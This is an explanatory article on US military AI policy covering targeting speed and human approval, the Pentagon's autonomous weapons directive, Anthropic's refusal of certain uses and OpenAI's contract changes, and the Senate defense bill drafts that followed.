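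The first day's pace shows how little human approval can mean. US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had shared the work equally, each would have had about 29 minutes per target:

20 teams × 1,440 minutes ÷ 1,000 targets = 28.8 minutes

That might be enough time to look at a recent satellite image, but probably not to order a new one and resolve a disagreement about what the building was. The number of teams is invented, and the teams would have had more time for any targets prepared before the war. Small Wars Journal cites a New Yorker report that a person using Maven could go from identifying a target to destroying it in four clicks.

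People also tend to trust a machine's suggestion, especially under time pressure. Just Security cites reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, often treated its recommendations as though a person had made the decision. A ban on fully autonomous weapons allows this, because someone still approves each target.

More mundane rules might have saved the school. A military could set a maximum age for the intelligence behind a target, or require a fresh check for schools and hospitals nearby. An AI company is badly placed to write such rules because it doesn't know how a particular headquarters works. If it tried to enforce them during a war, the Pentagon's complaint about suppliers interfering in operations would be much stronger. A Just Security article on the Anthropic dispute argues that the attention to autonomous weapons left little room to discuss how military AI could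 protect civilians.

### What existing rules already require

International law already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from military targets and to take precautions against harming civilians, whichever software they use. Commanders remain responsible, but the law doesn't specifically ban autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is the directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which dates from 2012 and was last revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The military must test these weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must review most of them before development begins and again before forces use them.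 The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an emergency.

When the Pentagon released the 2023 version of the directive, Michael Horowitz, one of the officials responsible, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The "appropriate" human judgement it requires may mean that a commander decides where and when to launch a drone that then picks its own targets. OpenAI's clause may therefore forbid little, because it applies only where a rule requires human control, and the directive requires human judgement rather than control.

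Anthropic's limit went further, because it kept Claude out of fully autonomous weapons even if senior officials had approved them. But it was narrower in one respect, because Amodei's definition covers weapons that remove people "entirely". It may not include weapons that choose their own targets while a person watches and can stop them, which the directive counts as autonomous. Most such weapons also don't need a frontier model, so the limit adds little in practice for now.

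Anthropic's surveillance limit adds more, because some of this surveillance is legal and Anthropic's model would be useful for it. The Constitution and several laws restrict how the government collects Americans' private information, but as Amodei pointed out, agencies can buy a great deal of it. The work involves reading and connecting huge numbers of messy records, which suits a frontier model. An agency could still try it with an open-weight model, but would probably make more mistakes.

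Company limits can also be more stable than government policy. Hegseth can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without asking Congress, and the June memorandum ordered him to update it within 90 days, by September 3. It is unclear whether he met that deadline. Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to him that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk, and asked what would happen if the update cut back testing or human judgement. If Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons had stayed in its contract, a new directive would not have changed it.

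Jack Shanahan, the first head of Project Maven, was less worried about the update itself. He told Breaking Defense that the 2023 version needed updating to account for recent AI. He thought modest changes were feasible in three months, but that a sweeping rewrite would be hard to do properly in that time.

### What changed after Anthropic refused

The best-documented effect of Anthropic's stand so far is the June memorandum, which did the opposite of what Anthropic wanted. It tried to stop suppliers from interfering with their models and ordered agencies to speed up the approval of models from several vendors. Shanahan said there was "absolutely no question" that the memorandum came from the dispute, and Horowitz also thought that its sections on companies clearly reflected it. People who support Anthropic's stand often hope that it will lead to better rules for everyone, even though the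 Pentagon replaced Claude.

The memorandum does rule out "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, calls the memorandum's commitments to civil liberties "lip service". Those commitments also don't address Amodei's concern, which was about lawful surveillance.

OpenAI's March amendment is the best evidence of an effect in the other direction. It added language on purchased data, Amodei's main example, within days of Anthropic's refusal. Without the dispute, OpenAI would have had much less reason to reopen a contract it had just signed. The customer boycott and the anger of its own staff probably contributed too, but they were largely reactions to the same dispute. It is not known whether the new clause has stopped any surveillance.

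#### Congress

By June, senators had introduced at least six bills on military AI. Elissa Slotkin's would prohibit certain uses and require AI weapons to make no more errors than trained human operators. Adam Schiff's would require the military to test systems in realistic settings with civilians present. Kirsten Gillibrand's would require additional human review when a system's output was uncertain.

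The Senate Armed Services Committee put some of these ideas into its draft of the annual defense bill, which it approved in June by 18 votes to 9. The draft largely follows a proposal by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the review process of Directive 3000.09 into law, so a defense secretary could no longer abolish that process alone. Operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon and shut it down, and the military would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon and set up a register of failures and near misses.

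This would do more than any company's contract because it would apply to every supplier. But it would not impose Anthropic's limits. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. On domestic surveillance, where company limits add the most, its draft is less specific than other Democratic senators' bills.

Several critics think the wording is too loose. "Appropriate" judgement is still open to interpretation, and one critic told Responsible Statecraft that similar language in Slotkin's bill was a "loophole". Enforcement may also be weak. The draft relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office, and the department has cut that office's proposed budget by two-thirds. The Brennan Center also found that the Pentagon had sharply reduced its work assessing risks to civilians.

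*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House had passed its own version of the bill by mid-October. An earlier draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a programme for reporting AI incidents and an update of the policy on autonomous systems. At the start of December, the two chambers had not passed a final bill, so none of these rules was yet law.

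It is hard to tell how much of this is due to Anthropic. The dispute made military AI front-page news just before the senators wrote their bills, but so did Minab, the wider war with Iran and the reported use of Claude in Venezuela. Members of both parties had also proposed the nuclear ban in 2023. The draft's rules on human responsibility for the use of force address the concerns raised by Minab at least as much as those raised by Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal probably helped put the subject on the agenda, but there is no good evidence that the bills depended on it.

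#### Public opinion and industry norms

Evidence of a change in public opinion is weaker still. The boycott of ChatGPT showed that some customers cared about the dispute, but customers who boycott a product are not typical of the public. A poll taken afterwards would also be hard to interpret, because the war began two days after Anthropic refused and any new unease about military AI might be a reaction to the war.

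There is also little sign that Anthropic's example has persuaded its rivals to insist on limits. In the May agreements, all eight companies accepted "lawful operational use", though some may have negotiated exceptions that are not public. OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company, which could spread its surveillance clause if others wanted it.

The Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomous weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and an internal memo has now set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Senate committee's draft would also require a command for robotics and autonomous systems.
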